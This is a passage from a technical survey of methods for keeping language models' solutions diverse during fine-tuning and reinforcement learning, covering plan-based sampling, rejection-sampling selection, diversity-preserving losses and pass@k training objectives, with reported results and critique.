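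### Results before reinforcement learning

Gurung and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and kept only the 1,833 training problems that it solved at most twice in 64 independent attempts. With four samples per problem, independent sampling solved 42 of them at the default temperature and 60 at T = 1.5, while GROOT solved 155. They estimate that independent sampling at T = 1.5 would need about 26 samples per problem to match GROOT. This estimate scales down from the 379 problems solved with 64 samples, assuming that problems solved grow in proportion to samples, but later samples solve fewer new problems than earlier ones. A power law through their results at 4 and 64 samples gives about 17.

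Separating planning from solving also lets the trainer set a different temperature for each. Averaged over solving temperatures, raising the planning temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 increased the number of problems solved from 146 to 169 for GROOT and from 143 to 162 for verbalized sampling. Raising the solving temperature helped only up to 1.0, and at 2.0 both methods fell to 141. Extra randomness did less damage in the plan than in the code, which fits the argument for choosing the approach first.

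They then fine-tuned the model on the correct responses and tested it, with ordinary prompts, on hard problems from two other benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and OJBench. Hard problems were again those the original model solved at most twice in 64 attempts. Average pass@64 across the two benchmarks was 5.2% before training and did not change after training on four independent samples per problem. It reached 15.5% with four GROOT samples and 17.5% with four verbalized ones. Sixty-four independent samples at T = 1.5 gave only 7.9%.

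These budgets leave out the planning call, but that doesn't explain the gap. Gurung and colleagues put the total compute at about 1.25 times that of independent sampling, and eight independent samples per problem, twice the nominal budget, gave only 5.3%. The training sets also differed in size. GROOT supplied 220 correct examples and verbalized sampling 194, compared with 44 from independent sampling with four samples per problem. But a shortage of examples cannot be the main reason either, because independent sampling with 64 samples per problem at T = 1.5 supplied 1,080.

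The choice of problems more clearly favours the new methods, because it selects those on which independent sampling does worst. On the full LiveCodeBench and OJBench sets, pass@64 was 34.2% with four independent samples, 40.9% with GROOT and 42.0% with verbalized sampling. Pass@1 fell from 21.8% before training to 20.6% with GROOT and 20.9% with verbalized sampling. Most of the gains came on problems of medium difficulty for the original model. On the hardest OJBench problems, GROOT raised pass@64 only from 2.0% to 2.4%.

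Much of the drop in pass@1 probably comes from longer responses. On Cobalt, the source of the training problems, the original model hit the limit of about 8,000 tokens in 3.4% of responses, compared with 28.2% for the GROOT model and 33.2% for the verbalized-sampling model. When the limit was doubled, the latter two models' pass@1 on the complete benchmarks rose to 22.1% and 22.6%, slightly above the 21.5% of the model trained on independent samples. The models therefore use different amounts of computation for the same number of attempts, and some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning.

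The fine-tuned models also did better when Gurung and colleagues had them repeatedly combine and revise their own answers. On hard Cobalt problems, ten rounds raised pass@1 from 4.2% to 10.6% for verbalized sampling and from 0.9% to 3.8% for independent sampling. With Nemotron3-Nano-4B, the second model they tested, the advantage was inconsistent, and a model trained on independent samples did best on two of the three benchmarks.

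### Training on incorrect solutions

Gurung and colleagues also trained on all responses, correct or not, and on only the incorrect ones. The table gives pass@64 on the hard problems from LiveCodeBench and OJBench.

| Samples per problem | Correct only | All | Incorrect only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 independent | 5.2% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| 64 independent, T = 1.5 | 7.9% | 6.5% | 7.4% |
| 4 GROOT | 15.5% | 12.3% | 12.8% |
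| 4 verbalized | 17.5% | 12.5% | 14.8% |

Training on incorrect solutions from either planning method improved the model more than training on correct solutions from independent sampling. Gurung and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than correctness.

That conclusion is too broad. Only 220 of GROOT's 7,332 responses (four to each of 1,833 problems) were correct. Unless the trainers reduced the incorrect set, it was about thirty times larger than the correct one and still did worse. Each correct example therefore helped far more than each incorrect one. The best evidence for the planning methods is the comparison between incorrect sets from four samples, which are similar in size and gave 12.8% and 14.8% against 5.5%.

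"Incorrect" here means that a program failed its tests, even if its approach was reasonable. In the train problem, the approach with a stated probability of 0.95 was to group trains by their starting city and use the small number of cities to limit the work per query. The plan was sensible, but the program failed. On problems this hard, many failures may contain mostly useful reasoning.

The second task gives a cleaner test of quality because its training sets are the same size. The model plans roughly the next 200 words of a novel, and each plan is scored by the percentage by which it reduces perplexity, a measure of how poorly the original model predicts the real passage. Before training, 9.5% of passages had at least one plan in 32 that reduced perplexity by 10% or more. Training on GROOT's best plans raised this to 15.4%, compared with 14.1% for a random selection and 11.1% for the worst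 plans. For verbalized sampling, the figures were 16.4%, 15.3% and 13.4%. Even the worst plans helped, but GROOT's gain was nearly three quarters smaller with them than with the best plans.

The programming results suggest only that, on problems a model almost never solves, how it generates its training responses can matter more than whether they are correct. When correct solutions are plentiful, a trainer has no reason to keep incorrect ones. On the full LiveCodeBench and OJBench sets, training on incorrect GROOT solutions lowered pass@1 from 21.8% to 19.9%.

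### Learning from a larger teacher

A stronger model can generate the training data instead. Gurung and colleagues used Qwen3-235B as a teacher and allowed all models about 16,000 tokens per response because the teacher's solutions were long. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on independent samples from the teacher raised its pass@64 on the hard LiveCodeBench and OJBench problems from 5.8% to 13.4%. The model did better when trained on its own GROOT solutions (20.1%) or verbalized solutions (22.8%). When the teacher did the planning and solving for these two methods, the scores fell to 17.8% and 17.7%.

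The advantage over the teacher's independent samples disappeared on hard problems from Cobalt, the source of the training problems. There, pass@64 was 39.3% with the teacher's samples, 39.5% with the smaller model's own GROOT solutions and 40.3% with its verbalized ones. Using a larger teacher can also work better than relying on the small model alone. With Nemotron3-Nano-4B, a 120-billion-parameter teacher raised GROOT from 19.9% to 25.7% and verbalized sampling from 20.8% to 27.4%. Even without the teacher's help, both methods beat independent samples from it.

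### What remains after reinforcement learning

Gurung and colleagues used planning only to prepare the fine-tuning data. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the models sampled from ordinary prompts and trained with MaxRL, an objective meant to favour success over several attempts. Pass@64 on the hard LiveCodeBench and OJBench problems was:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, before RL | Qwen, after RL | Nemotron, before RL | Nemotron, after RL |
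|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 11.4% | 9.8% | 30.3% |
| 4 independent samples | 5.2% | 10.9% | 8.8% | 33.3% |
| 4 GROOT samples | 15.5% | 18.0% | 19.9% | 31.0% |
| 4 verbalized samples | 17.5% | 16.0% | 20.8% | 33.6% |

With Qwen, both planning methods still led, but by less. The best model trained on independent samples, using eight samples per problem at T = 1.5, reached 12.3%. The verbalized-sampling model got worse on these benchmarks but improved from 30.2% to 37.8% on hard Cobalt problems, so reinforcement learning seems to have fitted it more closely to the kind of problem it trained on.

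Gurung and colleagues recommend GROOT as the starting point for reinforcement learning, but the evidence for preferring it is weak. With eight samples per problem, the order reverses, and verbalized sampling reaches 17.0% compared with GROOT's 15.4%. On the novel-planning task, GROOT was the only method whose score on the 10% perplexity measure improved, rising from 15.0% to 26.3%, while verbalized sampling fell from 16.6% to 8.7%. That result comes from a single run per method, and the reward also penalized plans that helped predict unrelated passages.

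With Nemotron, planning sped up training but did not clearly improve the final result, since its lead had nearly disappeared by the end. The verbalized-sampling model reached a pass@8 of 40% on the validation problems after 28 steps and the GROOT model after 48, compared with 64 for independent sampling and 68 with no fine-tuning.

Planning inside the reinforcement-learning loop would be harder, because responses written with a hidden approach come from a different distribution than responses to the plain problem. Updating the plain policy on them creates the same mismatch as sampling at one temperature and updating at another. *PRISM* (2026) instead proposes training the model to produce different correct solutions through a controllable sampling method, and claims that this preserves diversity during reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

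The planning experiments also cover only one round of self-training. Even within that round, doubling the samples from four to eight per problem did not help. Before reinforcement learning, GROOT's pass@64 fell from 15.5% to 14.7% and verbalized sampling's from 17.5% to 15.9%. Gurung and colleagues suggest that the model soon runs out of reasonable approaches that it can identify and carry out. A second round would draw its plans from the fine-tuned model, and they did not test whether those plans would be more or less varied than the first set.

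## Choosing which correct solutions to keep for training

After sampling and checking solutions, the trainer must decide which correct ones to train on. The simplest rule is to keep them all, but this favours easy problems. Suppose a model solves three problems 60, 8 and 1 times in 64 samples each. Keeping everything gives the first problem 87% of the training data, the second 12% and the third 1%. With a cap of four solutions per problem, the shares become 44%, 44% and 11%.

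The pool is also lopsided within each problem. Let the first problem be the handshake problem, where 57 of the 60 correct solutions halve a product and 3 use the running sum. Fine-tuning minimizes the cross-entropy

−Σ q_i log π_i

where q_i is the share of solution i in the problem's training data and π_i is the probability the model gives it. The minimum is at π_i = q_i, so a model that fits the data exactly copies its proportions, here 95% to 5%. Selection changes q_i, and with it the mix of solutions that the model learns to produce.

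A selection procedure can have four steps:

1. Remove duplicates, leaving one copy of each distinct solution.
2. Cap the number of solutions per problem.
3. Give harder problems more solutions.
4. If a problem still has more solutions than it needs, prefer those least like the ones already kept.

The trainer keeps both approaches to the handshake problem if it removes duplicates before capping the number of solutions. Applying the cap first, with a random choice of four from the 60 solutions, leaves out the running sum 81% of the time.

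### Removing duplicates

In their RFT experiments on GSM8K, Yuan and colleagues first discarded solutions with a wrong answer or a false equation, then kept one solution per distinct equation list. When two solutions had the same list, the researchers kept the one whose text differed more from the other solutions already selected, measured by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another.

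For LLaMA-7B, removing duplicates cut the training set from about 400,000 examples to 47,000. Its accuracy fell from 43.6% to 41.7%, but the three other models compared gained between 0.8 and 2.2 points. Removing duplicates therefore saved almost nine tenths of the training with little or no loss of accuracy. Much of that saving is possible without removing duplicates, though. LLaMA-7B was almost as accurate, at 41.1%, when trained on an eighth of the original set with duplicates included, about 50,000 examples.

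The table shows how accuracy changed with the number of distinct solutions. The counts are for LLaMA-7B, and those for LLaMA2-13B are almost the same.

| Samples per problem | Distinct solutions per problem | LLaMA-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 37.6% | 52.1% |
| 3 | 1.44 | 39.0% | 51.9% |
| 6 | 1.74 | 39.5% | 52.2% |
| 12 | 2.20 | 41.6% | 53.1% |
| 25 | 2.93 | 40.9% | 52.6% |
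| 50 | 3.94 | 40.7% | 54.5% |
| 100 | 5.25 | 41.7% | 54.8% |
| 100 from each of four models | 12.84 | 49.3% | 55.4% |

LLaMA-7B did no better with 100 samples than with 12, even though the number of distinct solutions more than doubled. It then gained 7.6 points from solutions pooled across four models. Yuan and colleagues credit the greater variety, but the pool also contained solutions from stronger models, which may have contributed to the gain. LLaMA2-13B, the strongest of the four, gained only 0.6 points from the same pool.

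A second result is harder to attribute to better teachers. The 33-billion-parameter model did not improve after RFT on its own samples, but solutions pooled from the four smaller models raised its score from 54.6% to 56.5%. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) also suggests that mixed sources help. It reports that fine-tuning on responses from two teachers removed 62% of a base model's diversity, and that later fine-tuning on data from many sources recovered a median of 40% of the loss.

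### Deciding what counts as distinct

Equation lists can split one approach into several. In one GSM8K problem, a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. Yuan and colleagues show five solutions that their rule treats as different:

- 12/60 = 0.2, then 0.2 × 50 = 10
- 12/60 = 0.2, then 50 × 0.2 = 10
- 50/60 = 0.8333, then 12 × 0.8333 = 10
- 12 × 50/60 = 10
- 12 × (50/60) = 10

The problem has only two approaches: finding the pay per minute and finding the fraction of an hour worked. Yuan and colleagues kept the reordered versions to teach the model that the order doesn't matter. But if at most four solutions are kept, these versions can fill all four places.

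For code, a trainer could distinguish some approaches by how running time grows with the size of the input. For example, a program that sorts a whole list to find its k-th smallest number slows down differently as the list grows than one that keeps a small heap. But different algorithms can also slow down at the same rate. Comparing outputs is little help, because correct programs give the same output on every test unless the problem allows several valid answers.

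The trainer can use embeddings to compare any kind of text. A second model turns each solution into a vector, and solutions with distant vectors count as different. This is fast, but the distance also reflects wording and layout, so a paraphrase can look more distinct than a new method written in the usual style. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) uses selection by full-text embeddings as a baseline for its own measure of how far two lines of reasoning diverge.

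Using a language model to group solutions by approach, as Lee and colleagues did with GPT-5.2, comes closest to identifying the differences that matter. It also requires the most computation, and the model can make mistakes. Comparing every pair takes 1,770 judgments for 60 solutions but only 10 for five, so it makes sense to remove obvious duplicates first by comparing the solutions' lists of equations.

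### Balancing problems with a cap

In *OpenMathInstruct-1*, Toshniwal, Moshkov and colleagues (2024) used Mixtral, an open model, to generate 787,000 unique solutions to 6,978 MATH problems and about 1.04 million to 7,469 GSM8K problems. To select smaller training sets from these, they used what they call fair downsampling. They went through the problems in turn, taking one unused solution from each, and repeated this until the set was full. They skipped a problem once its solutions ran out.

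With room for 12 solutions, fair downsampling takes 6, 5 and 1 from the three problems in the opening example, while a random draw from the whole pool would take about 10, 1 and 0. The method therefore works like a per-problem cap that adjusts to the size of the training set. It raised accuracy from 74.3% to 75.3% on GSM8K and from 35.0% to 37.0% on MATH. The larger gain on MATH makes sense because its problems vary more in difficulty, so a random draw is more uneven.

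Toshniwal and colleagues also found a case where less variety was better. Some of their solutions used Python code and others only text. Text-only solutions made up 35.1% of the MATH data, and removing them for problems that also had code solutions improved results. Code does arithmetic more reliably, which apparently outweighed the benefit of keeping both formats.

### Weighting by difficulty

A cap can't help a problem with no correct solutions. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined MetaMathQA, a popular training set generated with GPT-3.5. Of the MATH problems at the hardest of five levels, 51.1% had no new correct solution, and that level supplied only 10.5% of the examples, because every problem got the same number of attempts.

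More attempts can fix much of this. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, the model that Tong and colleagues used to generate solutions, solved 90% of a set of MATH test problems at least once when it had more than 100 attempts at each. With enough attempts, coverage passed 99%. They proposed two ways to distribute the extra attempts:

- Uniform keeps sampling until every problem has the same number of correct solutions. They used 40.
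- Prop2Diff sets a target for each problem in proportion to its fail rate, the share of incorrect responses in an initial sample. The hardest problems have a target of 192, and every problem keeps at least one solution.

Both methods stop at a maximum number of attempts and keep whatever correct solutions they have found. The table shows both methods applied to the opening example without that limit, assuming that the first 64 samples give the true solve rates and that Prop2Diff's target is 192 times the fail rate.

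| Rule | Solved 60 of 64 | Solved 8 of 64 | Solved 1 of 64 | Total samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 60 (87%) | 8 (12%) | 1 (1%) | 192 |
| Cap of four | 4 (44%) | 4 (44%) | 1 (11%) | 192 |
| Uniform | 40 (33%) | 40 (33%) | 40 (33%) | about 2,900 |
| Prop2Diff | 12 (3%) | 168 (46%) | 189 (51%) | about 13,500 |

The hardest problem accounts for about 12,100 of Prop2Diff's samples, which would take about 20 minutes at the speed Tong and colleagues report, 35,000 samples per hour on one A100 GPU. This estimate is very uncertain, because one success in 64 is compatible with a true solve rate anywhere from about 0.04% to 8%. Prop2Diff's target barely changes across that range, but the number of samples needed to reach it varies by a factor of about 200.

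Tong and colleagues fine-tuned models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on about 590,000 examples from each method. Both methods gave better average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks than the same number of examples from ordinary rejection sampling, but they needed more samples to produce those examples. Llama3-8B's accuracy on MATH rose from 21.2% to 46.6%, though much of that gain may come from fine-tuning on correct solutions of any kind.

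They argue that the extra sampling is justified because a dataset only has to be generated once and can then train many models. This argument doesn't apply to self-improvement, where the policy has to produce new samples every round. With a fixed number of attempts, a trainer can still move some from problems the model nearly always solves to those it rarely solves. Neither method accounts for how solutions differ, so 189 correct solutions to a hard problem may all use the same approach.

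### Preferring solutions unlike those already kept

When there are more distinct correct solutions than can be kept for training, greedy selection is one way to choose among them. It starts with any solution, then repeatedly adds whichever remaining solution makes the selected set most diverse, until the set reaches its size limit.

The Vendi score is one way to measure the diversity of a set. Let K be a table of the similarities between n solutions, with 1 for a solution compared with itself, and let λ_i be the eigenvalues of K/n. The score is

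exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

The Vendi Score of a set of n solutions is 1 if they are all identical and n if they have nothing in common, so it can be read as an effective number of solutions. Suppose the trainer has already selected the solution that halves the product. Adding a paraphrase of it, with a similarity of 0.9, gives a score of 1.22. Adding the running-sum solution instead, with a similarity of 0.3, gives 1.91, so greedy selection picks the running sum.

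Determinantal selection uses the determinant of K instead. The determinants for the same two pairs are 0.19 and 0.91, so this method selects the same pair. The determinant is zero whenever a set contains two identical solutions, however varied the rest are, while the Vendi score still reflects the variety of the others. The trainer can also account for quality by multiplying each entry of K by the quality scores of the two solutions it compares.

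Choosing solutions only for diversity can lower accuracy. Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) found this with greedy selection in *DIVE*, and suspected that it favoured poor solutions that happened to be unusual. They therefore removed responses with extreme embeddings before selecting. This protects against garbled text, but it can also remove a sound approach that the model rarely uses, which is the kind of solution that diversity selection is meant to keep.

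*Reasoning Path Divergence* uses its measure of divergence to select both problems and solutions, building a training set of 100 problems with three solutions each. This avoids including problems whose solutions are all alike, but it also favours problems with several approaches over those with only one.

A selection rule can't keep an approach that was never sampled. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* found a Vendi score of only about 1.3 for 16 responses to a GSM8K problem. When samples are that similar, it is better to change the prompt or sample from other models before refining the selection rule.

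### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

A verifier that compares final answers also accepts solutions that are right by luck. One problem from Yuan and colleagues concerns a German class with 8 students. Another 8 show interest, a quarter of those newcomers drop out, and then 2 more people leave, so 12 remain. After several further changes, the answer is 19. Two of the three solutions that Yuan and colleagues print for this problem are wrong:

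- One takes a quarter of all 16 students instead of the 8 newcomers, forgets the 2 who left, and gets 12 anyway.
- The other makes the same mistake about the quarter, subtracts the 2, and gets 10. It later counts those 10 students twice and skips another 2 who dropped out, which brings it back to the correct running total.

Every equation in both solutions is true, so the calculation check doesn't catch them. Their mistakes give them unusual equation lists, so the deduplication rule keeps them. Yuan and colleagues present both as examples of varied reasoning and say the solutions they keep are similar in quality to human ones.

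Selecting for diversity gives lucky solutions more weight. At LLaMA-7B's average solution counts per problem, a lucky solution that appears once makes up about 2% of a problem's data before deduplication (one in 53) and 19% afterwards (one in 5.25).

Weighting by difficulty makes this worse. Suppose 1 in 100 attempts at any problem reaches the right answer by luck. If the model also solves the problem soundly in 90 of 100 attempts, about 1% of its correct responses are lucky. If it does so in only 1 of 100, half are lucky, and under Uniform about 20 of that problem's 40 training solutions would contain faulty reasoning.

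Hints can produce false positives much more often than chance does. When Toshniwal and colleagues showed Mixtral a reference solution and asked for a version with code, many of the programs simply printed the answer. The copying took too many forms to filter out easily, so they replaced the intermediate results in the reference solutions with letters. With these masked hints, Mixtral solved 85.9% of MATH training problems at least once in 224 samples, up from 80.1% without hints. Toshniwal and colleagues believe solutions with flawed reasoning are rare in the final dataset, but they give no measured rate.

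How much this matters depends on the verifier. An argument that reaches the right conclusion through faulty steps can't pass Lean's proof checker. Unit tests catch some faulty programs, but a wrong program passes if no test covers the case it gets wrong. For word problems, a trainer can change the numbers and see whether the same method still works. If the German class starts with 12 students instead of 8, the correct count after the first departures is 16, but the first faulty method gives 15.

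### Whether more solutions per problem help

Researchers disagree about how much it helps to collect more solutions to the same problems. Gurung and colleagues report that Guha and colleagues (2025) found it can improve a model as much as adding new problems, but their own experiments showed little effect. Their model's pass@64 on hard problems from LiveCodeBench and OJBench was 8.0% after training on 4 independent samples per problem at T = 1.5, and 7.9% with 64 samples per problem.

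These findings may not conflict, because Gurung and colleagues barely changed the number of correct solutions per problem. They trained only on problems that the model almost never solved, so even 64 samples gave an average of fewer than three correct solutions for each solved problem. The extra samples mainly increased the number of problems solved.

Yuan and colleagues' results are a better test because their models solved most of the training problems. For four LLaMA models, the table compares the effect of doubling the number of problems with the effect of roughly doubling the number of distinct solutions.

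| Change in training data | Gain in GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Twice as many problems, one human solution each | 4.7 to 7.0 points |
| From about 1.2 to 2.2 distinct solutions per problem | 1.0 to 5.3 points |
| From about 2.2 to 3.9 distinct solutions per problem | −0.9 to 1.7 points |

New problems helped more for every model, though the comparison isn't exact because the models in the first row weren't trained on any generated solutions. A second distinct solution still helped, and it is often easier to get than a new problem with a reliable answer. Adding more than two or three solutions brought only small gains on these easy word problems. All of these figures measure single-attempt accuracy, so they may not reflect a benefit that appears only over many attempts.

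### Fine-tuning losses that keep several solutions alive

Selecting diverse solutions matters less if the training loss then reduces the model's diversity. When a problem has only one solution in the training data, cross-entropy pushes the probability of that solution towards 1 and of every alternative towards 0. *SED-SFT* (2026) and *TMS* (2026) both attribute the loss of diversity during fine-tuning to this effect.

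*TMS* reports that fine-tuning on MATH raised pass@1 but sharply reduced answer entropy, a measure of how much the final answers vary between samples. The drop is weak evidence that the model lost solution approaches, because each MATH problem has one right answer and so answer entropy falls as a model improves. A model that always reached the right answer would have an answer entropy of zero, even if it used five different approaches.

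Keeping several solutions per problem reduces the pressure towards a single one, but the solutions still compete for probability because they share the same input. Fan and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Learning Diverse Responses with Prefix-Conditioned Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Gurung and colleagues describe the method as putting random tokens before the problem, so that different solutions have different inputs.

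If a model is fine-tuned in the ordinary way on four solutions to a problem, a perfect fit gives each solution a probability of one quarter, and random sampling of words determines which one the model produces. If each solution is trained with its own prefix, it can have a probability close to 1 after that prefix. In principle, using a new random prefix for each response could then vary the approach even at a low temperature, without the errors that a high temperature causes. It is less clear why this would work on new problems, because a random prefix has no natural connection to any approach.

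Other methods change how much each token counts during training. *SED-SFT* encourages alternatives only at tokens where the model has a real choice. Fixed connecting words and structural tokens offer almost no choice, and variety there can lower accuracy. The method measures choice by adding up the probabilities of the model's top few options, and a sum close to 1 means there is little choice.

*PriFT* (2026) addresses a feedback loop in DFT, a method that weights each token by the probability the current model assigns it. Tokens with high probability get more weight, which raises their probability further. PriFT instead takes the weights from the original pretrained model, so they stay fixed during training. In tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DFT left a large share of tokens with almost no entropy, while PriFT kept more uncertainty and performed well on pass@k.

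*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier method meant to keep the model from memorizing its training data. The method makes updates sparse and stops training on an example at a suitable point.

*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to neglect of rare patterns in the training data and forgetting of prior knowledge. Removing duplicates helps with the neglect of rare patterns because it gives a rare solution the same weight as a common one, but it doesn't address forgetting. To limit forgetting, a trainer can start each round from the original weights, as STaR does, or include solutions saved from earlier rounds.

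## Training for at least one success in k attempts

In RFT, a trainer can protect a rare approach by choosing which solutions the model imitates. Reinforcement learning has no separate selection step, so the trainer changes the reward instead. GRPO normally optimizes pass@1. Several newer methods optimize pass@k directly by rewarding a set of k responses if at least one is correct. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, expect this to encourage variety, because near-copies of one solution add little to the chance that at least one response is correct.

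### The gradient on one problem

Let p be the chance that one response to a problem is correct. Since pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k, its gradient with respect to the model's parameters is

∇pass@k = k(1−p)^(k−1) × ∇p

Here ∇p is the pass@1 gradient. The factor (1−p)^(k−1) is the probability that the other k − 1 responses all fail, which is the only case where one more success changes the result. The factor k appears because any of the k responses could be the one that changes the result. Both factors are scalars, so for any one problem the pass@k gradient has the same direction as the pass@1 gradient and differs only in size.

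| Chance of success p | Multiplier, k = 4 | Multiplier, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.88 | 7.46 |
| 10% | 2.92 | 3.83 |
| 25% | 1.69 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.004 | 0.0000008 |

With k = 4, problems that the model solves less than 37% of the time get a larger step than before, and easier problems get a smaller one. With k = 8, the threshold is 26%.

In the handshake example, the policy's accuracy was 70%, so the multiplier for k = 4 is 4 × 0.3³, or about 0.11. The logit of the halved product now rises by 0.019 instead of 0.18, and the logit of the running sum rises by 0.003 instead of 0.03. The ratio is still six to one, and the running sum still loses probability, but about nine times more slowly.

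The difference grows as accuracy rises. With the same step size as before, pass@1 training takes about 50 steps to go from 90% to 99% accuracy on this problem, while pass@4 training takes more than three million. In practice, pass@4 training ends at around 90%, and the running sum keeps whatever probability it still has.

### Estimating the gradient from samples

The trainer doesn't know p and must estimate the gradient from a limited number of responses. The most direct way is to draw k responses and give them all a reward of 1 if any is correct and 0 otherwise. A wrong response then gets as much credit as a correct one in the same set. This undeserved credit depends only on the other responses, so it averages out over many sets, but it makes each update very noisy. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*,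 point out that the variance grows in proportion to k. When each response has its own reward and the trainer averages over k of them, the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/k.

They reduce the noise with a leave-one-out baseline. Each response's advantage is the best reward in the set minus the best reward among the other responses:

A_i = max(r_1, …, r_k) − max(all rewards except r_i)

If exactly one response is correct, it gets an advantage of 1 and the others get 0. If two are correct, every advantage is 0, because the set would have succeeded without either one. This estimate is unbiased, but most sets give no update. With k = 4, the chance of exactly one success is highest at p = 0.25, and even then 58% of sets have no effect.

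Tang and colleagues also tried subtracting the average advantage within the set. A single success among four then gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25, so the failures also contribute to the update. This subtraction changes the objective slightly. With independent responses and right-or-wrong rewards, the expected update is exactly the gradient of pass@(k−1), so setting k = 4 trains the model for pass@3.

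In one experiment, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH for at least one success in four attempts gave only a slight advantage over ordinary policy-gradient training in pass@4 on the training problems. The reported gains were larger on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems.

### Averaging over every set of k

A trainer usually samples more than k responses per problem and can form many sets of k from them. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) introduces PKPO, which averages over all of these sets and therefore works for any k up to the number of responses, n.

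Suppose n = 8 and k = 4, which gives 70 possible sets. If only one response is correct, it belongs to 35 sets and is the only success in each, so its weight is 35/70, or 0.5. If two are correct, each is the only success in 20 sets and has a weight of 0.29. The weight falls to 0.14 with three correct responses, 0.06 with four and 0.01 with five. With six or more, it is zero, because every set of four contains at least two successes. Wrong responses always have a weight of zero, since removing one never makes a set worse.

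Averaging makes better use of the same samples. At p = 0.3, it gives a nonzero update from a group of eight 93% of the time, compared with 65% for splitting the group into two separate sets of four and applying the leave-one-out rule to each.

PKPO also handles rewards between 0 and 1, such as the share of unit tests that a program passes. The objective becomes the expected best reward among k responses. The trainer estimates it by sorting the rewards and weighting each by the share of sets of k responses in which it is the largest. With eight responses and k = 4, the best reward gets a weight of 0.50, the next four get 0.29, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.01, and the three worst get none. Each response's weight in the update is the average amount by which it raises the best reward in a set. The computation takes little more than sorting the rewards.

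With graded rewards, k can change which policy is best, as well as how fast training reaches it. Walder and Karkhanis illustrate this with a policy that draws numbers with an adjustable mean and a standard deviation of 0.1. The reward is the square of the number up to 1 and zero above 1. As k grows, the best mean moves closer to 1, because more draws can overshoot as long as one lands just below 1. With right-or-wrong rewards on a single problem, the best policy is to be correct every time, whatever k is.

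Another option is to estimate the multiplier (1−p)^(k−1) and apply it to ordinary advantages. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2026) estimates it for each response using only the other responses in the group, which keeps the result unbiased. If k = 4 and one of eight responses is correct, the estimated chance that three attempts fail is 1 for the correct response, because the other seven all failed. For each wrong response, it is 0.57, because the other seven include one success.

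### The closed form, worked for a group of eight

Chen and colleagues adapt GRPO in three versions. The first splits a group of responses into separate sets of k, gives each set a reward of 1 if it contains a success, and normalizes these rewards as GRPO does. Each response gets its set's advantage. With 32 responses and k = 8, this leaves only four sets to compare. The second version draws random, overlapping sets from the same responses, and the third directly calculates the average over all possible sets.

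Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. With N responses, of which c are correct, the average reward over all sets is

R = 1 − C(N−c, k) / C(N, k)

and the standard deviation is σ = √(R(1−R)). The advantages are

A_correct = (1 − R) / σ

A_wrong = (1 − R − C(N−c−1, k−1) / C(N−1, k−1)) / σ

With eight responses, one of them correct, and k = 4, half of the 70 possible sets of four contain the correct response. R and σ are therefore both 0.5, and the correct response has an advantage of 0.5/0.5 = 1.00. Each wrong response belongs to 35 sets, 20 of which have no success, so its advantage is (0.5 − 20/35)/0.5 = −0.14. The table compares these advantages with GRPO's.

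| Correct out of 8 | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong | Closed form, correct | Closed form, wrong | Closed form as a share of GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 1.00 | −0.14 | 38% |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.52 | −0.17 | 30% |
| 3 | 1.29 | −0.77 | 0.28 | −0.17 | 21% |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.77 | −1.29 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

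When five or more of eight responses are correct, every set of four contains a success, so all sets have the same reward and there is no update. GRPO, by contrast, gives its largest penalty to the single failure on a problem that the model solves seven times out of eight.

Within each row, the closed form shrinks both of GRPO's advantages by the same proportion. It is therefore equivalent to GRPO with a weight on each problem that depends only on the number of correct responses. Even the hardest problems get smaller advantages than under GRPO, so training is slower at the same learning rate. Chen and colleagues found that raising the learning rate fixes this.

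They also tested whether the benefit comes from giving wrong responses some credit, as the first two versions do when a wrong response shares a set with a correct one. They randomly marked 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong responses as correct during ordinary training. Both pass@1 and pass@k got worse, and more so with more false rewards, so random credit for wrong responses does not explain the benefit.

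### Results with PKPO

Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B with 16 responses per problem and k set to 1, 2, 4 or 8. For mathematics, they trained and tested on separate parts of MATH. For code, they trained on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and tested on HumanEval, a similar set. The reward for code was the share of unit tests passed. The table gives averages over three runs, with ordinary training (k = 1) before the arrow and training for k = 8 after it.

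| Model and test | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, MATH | 22.2% → 20.7% | 37.1% → 42.6% | 42.6% → 48.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH | 51.2% → 48.6% | 55.4% → 59.0% | 56.8% → 61.9% |
| Gemma2-9B, HumanEval | 37.7% → 35.8% | 55.1% → 65.6% | 61.0% → 71.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B, HumanEval | 67.4% → 63.6% | 71.1% → 76.8% | 72.8% → 79.3% |

Pass@16 rose by 5 to 11 points, while pass@1 fell by 2 to 4. For each k used in training, the models trained for that k had the best pass@k.

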